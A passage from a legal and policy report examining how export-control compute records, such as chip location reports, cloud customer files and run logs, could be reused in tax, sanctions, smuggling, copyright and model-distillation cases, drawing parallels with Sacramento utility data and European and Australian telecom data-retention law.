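The 1981 opinion is a less reliable guide for other agencies. Section 12(c), as Simms quoted it, did not include the newer sentence about case-by-case sharing. A court could read that sentence as a limit. A bulk transfer to the IRS would then be inconsistent with an applicable law, so the Paperwork Reduction Act would not permit it. Commerce could answer that the sentence uses "may" without "only" and leaves older permissions alone. The stronger view is probably that the opinion still supports sharing as such, but no longer supports routine sharing with agencies that have no export-control role. If the monthly reports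 fell outside the newer sentence, the opinion would apply to them almost unchanged.

### Verification data under the chemical weapons law

Congress gave other agencies broader access when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare them and admit international inspectors, so that other countries can check for hidden weapons programmes. *Confidentiality of information*, 22 U.S.C. 6744, governs the confidential business information that the government receives through these declarations and inspections.

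| Who wants the record | Export-control records | Confidential chemical records |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds release to be in the national interest | Only if the government finds the same, normally after 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects |
| Congress | On request from a committee's chairman or senior minority member | The same, in writing |
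| Other federal agencies | Compulsory exchange for export enforcement; otherwise case by case | Compulsory, to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law" |

The last row matters most. If a declaration helped to show that a company had dumped waste illegally or underpaid its taxes, the government would have to give it to the agency that enforces the relevant law. The government would also have to provide the information in any legal proceeding where it was relevant, and protect confidentiality only as far as it could without harming the case. The company has a right to notice and a hearing before its confidential information goes to a newspaper, but not before these disclosures, so it could not object before a prosecutor saw the information. An official who knowingly makes a prohibited disclosure can go to prison for up to five years, but giving the information to another agency to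 enforce a law is not prohibited.

The founding statute names the further use, so this reuse was planned and is not function creep. It also shows that data collected to verify a treaty can lawfully be used in general law enforcement. If governments agreed to declare their AI chips to one another, a US implementing law could copy this clause, and data centres' declarations would then be available as evidence to every federal agency. The statute's text can't show how often agencies have used chemical declarations in unrelated cases.

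### The 2025 order on information silos

The export statute lets officials decide case by case whether to share records, so a president can influence those decisions. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (Trump, 2025). It orders agencies to give federal officials who are looking for waste, fraud and abuse full and prompt access to the agencies' unclassified records and computer systems. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order authorises agencies to share unclassified records with one another and consolidate them.

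The order appears to cover chip reports because, although they are confidential, a company's commercial information is not normally classified. But its stated purpose is narrower. The opening section of the White House text refers to duplication, overpayments and fraud, which mostly concern public spending. Officials could easily use that purpose to justify checking whether a data-centre operator had made false claims for a federal subsidy, but they would have to interpret it broadly to cover the operator's other affairs.

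An executive order can't override a statute, so the limit in 4820(h) still applies. But an official who might once have refused a doubtful request now has an instruction from the President that favours sharing. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order's real purpose is to serve the administration's deportation goals, not efficiency, and that it weakens privacy. In December 2025 Representative Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into statute, which would make it harder for a later president to withdraw. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

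### How much sharing happens

It is unknown how often Commerce gives export records to agencies without an export-control role, or whether it logs those transfers or has them audited. Section 4820(h) does not require Commerce to log the transfers, have them audited, or tell the company concerned. Commerce may keep a log under its own procedures or its agreements with other agencies.

Under the Privacy Act, an agency that discloses a citizen's record outside the agency generally has to log the date, purpose and recipient, and keep the log entry for at least five years. No equivalent rule covers records of a cloud company's chip deliveries. If the IRS received those records and found nothing wrong, the company would probably never learn that the IRS had examined them.

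Congress could learn more about past transfers without changing the law. The Act does not authorize Commerce to withhold export-control information from Congress or GAO, so a committee's senior minority member could request the files, and GAO could count the transfers. Counting them would be much easier if Commerce had logged them from the start.

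## What tax, sanctions, criminal and copyright cases could take from these records

Commerce's power to share records matters only if the records are useful to the people who receive them. An invented customer, Larkfield, can serve as a test case. Larkfield is an AI developer with its head office in Chicago and investors in several countries. It rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days to train a model. The chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, in a data centre owned by an American cloud company. Larkfield has no contract with that company. It buys the time from a reseller in Singapore at $2.50 per chip per hour, or $3.6 million in total.

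The rental leaves three records:

- The reseller keeps a customer file. Assume that it contains everything on the 2024 proposed cloud rule's list, from owners and payment details to log-in addresses.
- The cloud company keeps a location record, which its chip supplier also reports to Commerce: 1,000 H100s in Johor, about 15.8 million TPP, with the cloud company as the recipient.
- The cloud company also keeps a run log: one job on 1,000 chips, its start and end times, and the reseller's account number.

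Larkfield's name appears only in the customer file. An investigator who starts from the chips has to follow the account number to the reseller and then obtain the reseller's file.

A similar arrangement is already in dispute. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that says it takes its export-control duties extremely seriously. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose such details, that confidentiality agreements bound most of them, and that companies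 renting out only floor space and power might not know who ultimately used the chips.

The remote-access rule brings these scattered records together. Larkfield's rental is above the 12 million TPP threshold, so the cloud company would need a licence if Larkfield's ultimate parent were Chinese. The rule also covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so the cloud company can't rely on the reseller's Singapore address alone and will probably ask who is behind it.

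### What investigators can already demand

American investigators could obtain most of this information before anyone proposed compute monitoring.

| Who is asking | Usual tool | Approval needed first |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS, about a named taxpayer | Summons | None, but a court decides if the recipient refuses |
| The IRS, about taxpayers it can't name | John Doe summons | A federal judge |
| The Treasury's sanctions office | Written demand for information | None |
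| Prosecutors, for a cloud customer's identity and payments | Grand jury subpoena | None |
| Prosecutors, for a run log | Court order | A judge |
| A copyright owner who has sued | Civil subpoena | None, but the recipient can object in court |

The two rows on prosecutors are based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that sell storage or processing to the public. Prosecutors can use a subpoena under that law to get a customer's name, address, session times, length of service, network address, and means and source of payment, including a card or bank account number. The 2024 proposed cloud rule would have required providers to collect nearly the same information, plus the identities of beneficial owners. It would have given detectives few new rights, and its main effect would have been to ensure that the records existed, had been checked, and were kept for at least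 two years.

The location of the records is a bigger obstacle. Under a 2018 law, an American court can order the cloud company to produce records it keeps in Malaysia. But if the reseller has no presence in the United States, investigators would normally have to ask the Singapore authorities for its file, which can take months. Once the cloud company holds a copy of that file to satisfy the remote-access rule, investigators can get it with a subpoena in the United States.

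The existing tools also include some procedural steps that protect customers. When the IRS summons a taxpayer's records from a third party, it normally has to notify the taxpayer, who can ask a court to block the summons. If Commerce already has the record and shares it with the IRS case by case, the export statute doesn't require notice to the taxpayer or a judge's involvement.

### Tax

The location record is more useful for checking the cloud company's taxes than Larkfield's. A thousand H100s probably cost $25 million or more, and a Malaysian inspector could check whether that equipment appears in the cloud company's accounts. The record would not show how much profit the chips earned or who owned them, since the cloud company might be leasing them.

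Larkfield's own tax exposure in Malaysia depends on whether it has a "permanent establishment" there, roughly a fixed place through which it does business. Under the OECD's commentary on its model treaty, which many countries use as a template, a server can be a permanent establishment even with no staff on site, because it occupies a physical place, but a website can't. The company must also have the server at its own disposal. A company that leases and operates a server may meet this condition, but one that pays somebody else to host its software usually doesn't.

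Sixty days on machines that the cloud company runs would almost certainly not be enough. Two years on dedicated servers that Larkfield's engineers administered themselves would be a much closer case. The location record gives the address and the run log gives the duration, but control of the machines depends on the contract, which is in none of the three records. The treaty commentary wouldn't apply directly to Larkfield anyway, because the United States, unlike Britain, has no general income-tax treaty with Malaysia.

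Chicago is a more immediate worry. The city taxes leases of personal property and treats paying to use somebody else's computer as a lease. At the 2025 rate of 11 percent, the tax on $3.6 million would be $396,000. The tax depends on where the users are, not where the chips are, so the log-in addresses in the customer file become the useful evidence. If only a third of the use came from the Chicago office and the rest from staff in Texas, Larkfield could argue for a bill of $132,000. Log-in addresses are imperfect evidence, because a private network can make an engineer in Austin appear to be in Chicago. The city could also audit Larkfield directly and ask where its staff work.

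Larkfield might claim the federal research tax credit, which covers payments for the right to use computers in qualifying research. Research conducted outside the United States doesn't qualify, but the statute doesn't specify whether engineers in Chicago who train a model on chips in Johor are conducting research abroad. An auditor might not raise the question after seeing an invoice for "cloud services" from Singapore, but would after seeing a location record. The run log would confirm that the chips were busy for 60 days, and a single long job on all of them looks like training. The log couldn't show whether Larkfield was experimenting to resolve a technical uncertainty, as the legal test requires. Larkfield's engineering notes would be better evidence of that, and the IRS can summon them without Commerce's help.

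If a government taxed compute itself, as some economists have suggested, the tax office would calculate the bill from the run log instead of using the log only as supporting evidence. This reuse would be planned. The tax office would probably also want logs of small jobs, which a safety scheme with a high threshold would leave out.

In all these cases the IRS knows Larkfield's name. When it believes a group of people is probably not paying tax but doesn't know who they are, it can ask a federal judge to approve a John Doe summons. The IRS has to show that it is investigating an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing the group may have broken tax law, and that it can't readily get the names elsewhere. Since 2019 Congress has also required these requests to be narrowly tailored.

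The best-known example involves Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2016 a federal court in San Francisco let the IRS serve a summons for the records of all American customers from 2013 to 2015. Only 800 to 900 taxpayers a year had been reporting gains on bitcoin. Coinbase resisted, and the IRS narrowed its demand to accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year. In November 2017 a judge enforced the narrower summons, which covered about 14,000 customers. She ordered Coinbase to produce names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers and transaction records, but refused the request for its know-your-customer checks, because the IRS didn't need them to find out who might owe tax.

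The IRS could face a similar problem with compute. Some people rent out their own chips through online marketplaces, and some of them presumably don't declare the income. A John Doe summons to the marketplace would suit this problem well, but the Coinbase litigation over such a summons took a year and removed most customers from the demand. The IRS would avoid that process for any records it could request from Commerce. At present, those records cover chip deliveries abroad, so they would not include marketplace sellers in the United States.

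### Sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. A company not on these lists is still off limits if listed people together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The customer file uses the 2024 proposal's test of 25 percent or substantial control, which can give the opposite answer about whether a company is off limits.

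| Who is behind Larkfield | Whom the customer file names | Off limits under the 50 percent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One sanctioned investor with 30 percent | That investor | No |
| Three sanctioned investors with 20 percent each | None of them | Yes, because they hold 60 percent together |
| A sanctioned person who owns half of company A, which owns half of company B, which owns half of Larkfield | Possibly nobody, because the stake multiplies out at 12.5 percent | Yes, because each link in the chain reaches 50 percent |
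| A sanctioned person who owns no shares but runs the company | That person | No, although Americans may not sign a contract with them |

The second row is the most troubling, since anyone who knows the 25 percent threshold can split a stake to stay below it. A file that lists no sanctioned names is therefore weak evidence that the customer has no sanctioned owners. A sanctioned name is a good lead, but an investigator would still need the full share register to prove a violation.

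Chip sellers may soon need better ownership data to comply with export controls. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least 50 percent owned by them. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) likens the rule to OFAC's test. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. If it then takes effect, sellers will have reason to add up small stakes and trace chains of companies, and their files will be much more useful to OFAC than a list of 25 percent owners.

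The log-in addresses could matter even more. In December 2020, OFAC settled with BitGo, a California cryptocurrency company that had recorded users' IP addresses for account security but had not used them to check for sanctions. In OFAC's view, the addresses gave BitGo reason to know that some users were in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. BitGo paid $98,830 over 183 transactions. On the same reasoning, a provider that collects more data for one regulator also has to check it for compliance with another regulator's rules. If Larkfield's engineers logged in from Tehran, the log would be evidence against whichever company held it as well as against Larkfield.

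OFAC can demand the file directly from the American cloud company, so a transfer from Commerce would add little once OFAC suspected Larkfield. The transfer would be useful earlier, when OFAC was still trying to identify suspicious customers.

### Chip smuggling

Prosecutors brought several large chip-smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026, and public accounts of their evidence mention ordinary business papers, messages and money. The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought the servers from an American manufacturer and, prosecutors allege, sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly prepared false papers naming that company as the end user and set up thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse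 for inspectors to see. Surveillance cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Prosecutors also had messages from encrypted apps.

One of the two men, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The manufacturer's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

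The Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper relied on similar material. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty over exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The charges cite false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Banks' reporting duties make such transfers easier to find. In a related scheme, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

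Neither announcement mentions a cloud customer file or a run log, which isn't surprising because the defendants allegedly sold hardware and nobody was renting computing time. A run log could still have helped by showing that chips were idle. If Larkfield's 1,000 chips were replicas, they could not have run a job, and the cloud company would have had no revenue from them. However, a dishonest operator could invent records of both jobs and revenue, and in these cases the buyer's own people allegedly faked the evidence.

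The same goes for location records that depend on somebody looking at a label. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 audit in which the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were dummies. If so, a tax inspector relying on a register built from that audit would have been looking for equipment that had left the country. A ping-based location check is harder to deceive, because a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres from Johor, is too far away to answer a server in Johor within ten milliseconds.

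Using the register in a fraud case would be reuse, unlike using it in a smuggling case. If the operator told investors that it had 5,000 H100s in Johor and the register listed 1,000, prosecutors would have strong evidence that the statement was false. They would still need emails or witnesses to prove that the operator knew it was false. Prosecutors would not have to send somebody to count the chips, and the register might be how they noticed the fraud.

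The allegations about Speedmatrix are harder to investigate with the evidence used so far, because the chips may be exactly at the location listed in the papers and the question is who is using them. Such a case would need both the customer file and the run log, because the log identifies only an account. The remote-access rule is only weeks old, so courts have not yet tested such records.

### The Sacramento electricity records

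A Californian electricity company has already helped police look for crime in its customers' electricity use. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) supplies about 650,000 customers through smart meters, which record use hour by hour. Indoor cannabis farms need powerful lamps, so they use a lot of electricity in regular patterns. According to the digital-rights group EFF, whose lawyers represented the residents who sued, police asked SMUD several times a year to search its whole database for heavy users and suspicious hourly patterns. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips over more than a decade.

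High consumption has innocent explanations too. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* gives Alfonso Nguyen's account of two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched his home without a warrant. On the second, deputies accused him of growing marijuana and told him that SMUD, Sacramento's electric utility, had reported high usage. He says nobody in the house has ever grown marijuana. EFF also states that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines in two years and that owners of Asian descent received more than 85 percent of them. In one instance, a police official removed the non-Asian names from a list before forwarding it. Even a fairly good statistical signal can do harm if the people who receive the list choose which names to pursue.

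California law makes utilities keep consumption data confidential, with an exception for an "ongoing investigation". The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had printed those words on its request form. In Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), Judge Shelleyanne Chang found that SMUD broke the law by answering regular requests, made on this form, for data on whole zip codes. She reasoned, in a passage EFF quotes, that regular requests for everyone's data, with no report of a crime, are not an investigation. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop supplying data by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation.

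The judge rejected the claim that the programme violated the search-and-seizure clause of the state constitution, and she ruled for the city and its police chief. The order therefore binds the company that held the data and leaves the police free to keep asking for it. It does not require anybody to delete the tips already sent. A trial court's judgment doesn't bind other courts, though EFF argues that every public utility in California should take note.

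Compute records would support a similar search. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes the trade minister as saying that American officials can check with his government for confirmation. The article also cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. For example, an eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 125 in Larkfield's rental would draw up to about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. A hall of ordinary web servers could draw the same, and Larkfield's servers would draw much less on a quiet day.

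A run log is much better evidence, because it gives the number of chips directly. But officials would still have to infer, as in SMUD, that a long job on 1,000 chips produced a dangerous model or a model for a Chinese client, and a weather forecaster or a drug company might run a similar job. If officials searched every provider's logs for such jobs each quarter, they would be repeating the zip-code requests. Federal law gives Larkfield some protection, because prosecutors need a court order to get a run log, and the order requires specific facts relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation". A federal judge could find Chang's reading of similar words persuasive. That protection covers logs that providers hold, but not standing reports to a government department.

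### Copyright

Suppose a newspaper sues Larkfield for training its model on the newspaper's articles. The newspaper would want to know when Larkfield trained the model, on what scale, where, and on which texts. The run log gives the exact time and a rough scale. The job could have performed at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2 × 10²⁴ at 40 percent of peak speed. Larkfield would find it hard to explain that much computation if it told the court that it had only made small adjustments to somebody else's model. If the newspaper had sent Larkfield a warning letter before the job began, the start date would help show that Larkfield went ahead knowingly.

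The location record could help Larkfield. American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad, so proof that the training happened in Johor might defeat part of the claim. Location also mattered in London in 2025, when Getty Images dropped its complaint about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. With routine location records and run logs, both sides in such a case would know early which country's law applied.

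None of the records shows which texts Larkfield used. The newspaper would need the training data or the model's outputs to find out, and American courts have been willing to order a company to produce many outputs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their work and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. In June 2025, according to Law360, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to keep its chat logs, despite its objections about users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

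Wang refused OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text.

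In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demands an invasion of its users' privacy, though it says it complied with the order for the 20 million conversations. The publishers also have a strong case for the demands, because without the logs they could only guess how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The users had no say in either outcome, and most had presumably never thought of their conversations as evidence in someone else's dispute.

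For compute records, the preservation order is the most important part of this history. A court can suspend ordinary deletion once a provider's run logs matter to a lawsuit, even if the provider planned to delete them after two years or a safety law requires it to. Such an order can cover any logs the provider has not already deleted.

The order to produce is a less exact parallel because OpenAI was the defendant, whereas the cloud company in Johor would be a bystander, and federal courts protect bystanders from undue burden. The newspaper would have to show why it couldn't get the dates from Larkfield. But it would be asking for only one line of a log, containing no private conversation, and few judges would consider that a heavy burden. Copyright owners already use subpoenas to make internet companies identify the people behind IP addresses, so their lawyers would know what to ask for.

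### Copying a model through its outputs

Compute records might also support AI companies' complaints about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to somebody else's model and trains a new model on the answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, through networks of accounts that hide who is asking.

Existing law fits the practice badly. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a trade secret must be something its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The stronger argument is that coordinated false accounts let the copier learn more than any ordinary customer could. If that argument is right, the case would depend mainly on proving who controlled the accounts.

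Larkfield's records would help with part of this. The company whose model was copied has its own logs of the questions, with dates and account details. If 5,000 accounts stopped asking questions on 1 March and Larkfield's training job began on 3 March, the timing would look suspicious. A payment card or IP address found in both those accounts and Larkfield's customer file would be much stronger evidence. The run log might also show that Larkfield had used surprisingly little compute for such a good model, although a clever training method would produce the same record. No compute record would show that the answers were in the training data.

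The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had copied American models through distillation and which were supplying fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. In August, four senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both bills, like the one on information silos, have until early January 2027 to pass.

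Going by these descriptions, the House bill calls for an assessment and gives nobody a new right to cloud customers' files. But the assessment would need evidence, and Commerce, which would lead the work, already has the chip reports and can demand the KYC records of anyone subject to export controls. Its officials could reasonably regard distillation by a Chinese company as an export-control matter, in which case using the files for the assessment would stay within their purpose.

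The definition of the offence would then determine how far the search went. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) objects that the House bill relies heavily on violations of AI companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and prohibit much that poses little risk to security. If breaking those terms were enough to justify a search, a company that tightened its terms could increase the number of customers whose compute records the government might examine.

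## Telecom data retention and the widening of its uses

For about twenty years, governments have required phone and internet companies to keep customer records, and the history of those records shows what can happen to compute records. The records are metadata, which covers who contacted whom, when, for how long, and from where, but not the content of the communication. A phone company needs some metadata to send bills and would normally delete the rest. Compulsory retention laws make the company keep metadata on all its customers for a fixed period in case investigators ask for it later. A run log is the same type of record, since it gives the time and size of a computing job but not what the customer computed.

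### The European directive of 2006

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive. From 2006 it required member states to make phone and internet companies keep metadata for 6 to 24 months. The stated purpose was to investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime, but each state could define "serious crime" for itself.

Some national laws soon went further. A 2011 review by the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that eight states had ordered companies to keep the data for all criminal offences, for crime prevention or for general security. A 2002 EU directive on electronic privacy helped them, because it allowed retention to fight crime of any kind. Ten other states had defined serious crime, for example by a minimum prison sentence, and four used the phrase without defining it. By the time of the review, authorities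 were making more than two million requests a year, ranging from fewer than 100 in Cyprus to more than a million in Poland.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, annulled the directive in April 2014 in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and by Austrian applicants. The judges objected that it covered practically the whole population, set no objective limit on who could see the data, and required no court or independent body to approve access first. The directive had been in force for eight years, and annulling it did not repeal the national laws based on it. In November 2020 the European Parliament was still asking the Commission to take legal action against states that had not repealed theirs, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the Parliament (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

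### The Court's ranking of purposes

In December 2016 the CJEU applied the same reasoning to national laws. Deciding a Swedish case involving the phone company Tele2 together with a British challenge, it held that states may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. States may order retention only for serious crime, and only if it is targeted, for example at certain people, places or periods.

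Several governments argued that this was unworkable, and in October 2020 the Court partly relented in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net. The retention it permits depends on the type of data and the purpose. The table includes the Court's 2024 change for IP addresses.

| Data | National security | Serious crime | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, during a genuine and present or foreseeable threat | Targeted retention only | No |
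| IP addresses of the sender | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |
| Names and addresses of subscribers | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's |

The ranking also governs reuse. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, explain that authorities may use retained data only for the original purpose or for a more important one. Counter-terrorism officials may therefore use data kept for serious crime, but police investigating serious crime may not use data kept for national security. The Court confirmed this in 2022, in a case that began with an Irishman's murder conviction, which phone data had helped to secure. The Irish courts later upheld the conviction, so a breach of the rule doesn't necessarily exclude the evidence.

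In 2023 the Court applied the ranking to records that phone companies had already handed over. Lithuanian authorities had obtained data for a criminal investigation and then used it in a disciplinary case against a prosecutor accused of misconduct. The Court held that data that companies had kept and disclosed to fight serious crime could not be used in such a case, a restriction the American export statute does not contain.

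France has kept the Court's categories while avoiding most of their effect. According to the legal scholar L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, the French public prosecutor has affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994. Retention that was supposed to be exceptional has therefore been justified all the time, and France's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted this. Through a procedure known as a "quick freeze", investigators can then order a company to preserve particular items from the retained data and use them in a criminal case. This appears to turn national-security data into police data, which the Court's ranking forbids. A 2023 French Senate report found the law on this point uncertain.

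Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, name Denmark as another country where national-security retention has become permanent in practice. They also argue that Belgium's "targeted" retention covers almost the entire country because of the government's criteria for selecting areas. They work for the digital-rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, which oppose mass retention.

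### Copyright

Copyright owners were among the first private parties to ask for these records. Promusicae, a Spanish association of music producers, wanted the phone company Telefónica to name customers who shared songs on the KaZaA network. Telefónica refused, because Spanish law allowed disclosure only for criminal investigations, public security and national defence. In January 2008 the CJEU ruled that EU law allowed states to make companies identify customers in civil cases but didn't require it. The court said states had to strike a fair balance between property and privacy.

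In 2012 the Court went further in a Swedish case about audiobooks. It held that the Data Retention Directive did not stop a national law from letting publishers obtain a subscriber's name, because that law had a different aim. The directive's purpose limit therefore did not protect subscribers from disclosure under a separate law.

In 2009 France founded a public agency, Hadopi, to warn people whose internet connections had been used for illegal file-sharing. It has since merged into the regulator Arcom. Organisations of rights holders collected IP addresses on file-sharing networks and sent them to Hadopi, which asked internet companies for the matching names. Hadopi sent a first warning, then a second, and could refer persistent cases to prosecutors. Four associations challenged the decree that allowed it to process the data. Their challenge looked strong under the Court's 2020 ruling,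 because copyright infringement at this level is not serious crime.

In April 2024 the full court of 27 judges, which rarely sits together, ruled for the French system in principle. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* summarises the judgment as holding that keeping everybody's IP addresses is not always a serious interference with privacy, and that when it is not, fighting crime in general can justify it. For this, the official text on EUR-Lex requires "a genuinely watertight separation" between IP addresses, identities and other metadata, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed profile while the company holds them. The Court also required independent review before the agency linked a repeat offender's name to the titles of the files.

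The Court did this because investigators have no suspect if the only trace of an online offence is an IP address they can't match to a person. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* argues that the Court revised its position to rescue the agency, after governments had refused for years to apply the Court's rulings. Others read the judgment narrowly, as a decision about one unusual system. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy regulators, thinks the ruling can't justify keeping everybody's traffic and location data.

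Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court in the Hadopi case, now proposes almost exactly that. An advocate general gives the judges an independent opinion, which they often follow but need not. Szpunar's opinion of 3 September 2026 concerns a 2022 Belgian law that lets companies keep traffic and location data to detect fraud and attacks on their networks. Belgium's two previous retention laws had failed. The CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) reports that he found much of the new law incompatible with EU law. The law did not require companies to separate the categories of data, and it sometimes let them decide what to keep and for how long.

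Szpunar also suggested that the Hadopi reasoning could apply to all traffic and location data. A state could then order companies to keep everyone's data, even to fight ordinary crime, as long as they kept the categories of data separate throughout and held them no longer than strictly necessary. His argument has some force, because a company may now have to maintain separate, partly overlapping stores for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, and Szpunar thinks each extra store adds to the risk of a breach or misuse. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the Court has always treated keeping data and looking at it as two separate interferences, so securing the data doesn't excuse collecting it. The judges have not yet ruled.

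If they follow him, EU law will have moved in 18 years from letting a music association ask for some names to letting states store everybody's movements for ordinary policing. Each step was public and lawyers argued about it, so Koops's word "imperceptibly" fits badly. The scope of retention still grew far beyond what either side in the Promusicae case discussed.

### The case for keeping the data

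Police and prosecutors have reasons for wanting compulsory retention that are unrelated to expanding it. They use metadata to identify suspects and victims and to reconstruct what happened, and some crimes come to light only months later. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. A quick freeze, which orders a company to preserve data it still holds, cannot recover what has been deleted. The Netherlands, which has no general retention law for criminal cases, now supports an EU-wide law.

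There is much less statistical evidence than testimony on the value of retained data. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police forces couldn't say in how many cases metadata had been decisive. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, acknowledged in a 2024 Slovenian case that no empirical data had demonstrated the value of phone records, but it had "no doubt" that they could matter a great deal. Mildebrath and González Vidal report what they call the first academic study of the effect on crime, published in 2026 and covering 11 member states from 2000 to 2019. It found that crime fell significantly, but only a year or more after a state introduced retention, apparently because of deterrence rather than more arrests.

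That study supports police access more than it supports wide access. If people commit fewer crimes because they believe the police could trace them, the benefit comes from police access, and extending access to a copyright agency or a town council would probably add little.

Long retention periods are also hard to justify. The Commission found in its 2011 evaluation of the old directive that about 90 percent of the data police requested was at most six months old, and about 70 percent was at most three months old. Italy nevertheless keeps traffic data, in effect, for up to six years for organised crime and terrorism cases. The Commission's figures can understate the value of old records, because a few of them might solve the gravest cases. Compute records might also be useful for longer than phone records, since someone may discover what a model can do only long after it was trained.

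The Commission wants to try again. It asked for views in May and June 2025 and received more than 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed, according to Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?*. It planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July 2026 the Parliament's researchers wrote that the results were still unpublished and that the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Germany has had no compulsory retention in force since 2010, but its cabinet now wants internet companies to keep IP addresses for three months.

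### Australia's closed list and the power behind it

Australia's parliament tried to specify in law who could see retained data, which the European directive had not done. Its data retention law of March 2015 makes phone and internet companies keep metadata for two years. Before then, according to Computerworld's *Dozens more government agencies accessing metadata*, bodies including the Taxi Services Commission, the National Measurement Institute and the animal-welfare charity RSPCA obtained metadata under Australia's interception law. Members of parliament recognised that two years of everybody's metadata would be more revealing, so they limited access under the interception law to police forces, anti-corruption commissions and a few regulators. Officials counted 63 agencies using that law to obtain metadata in 2015–16 and 20 a year later.

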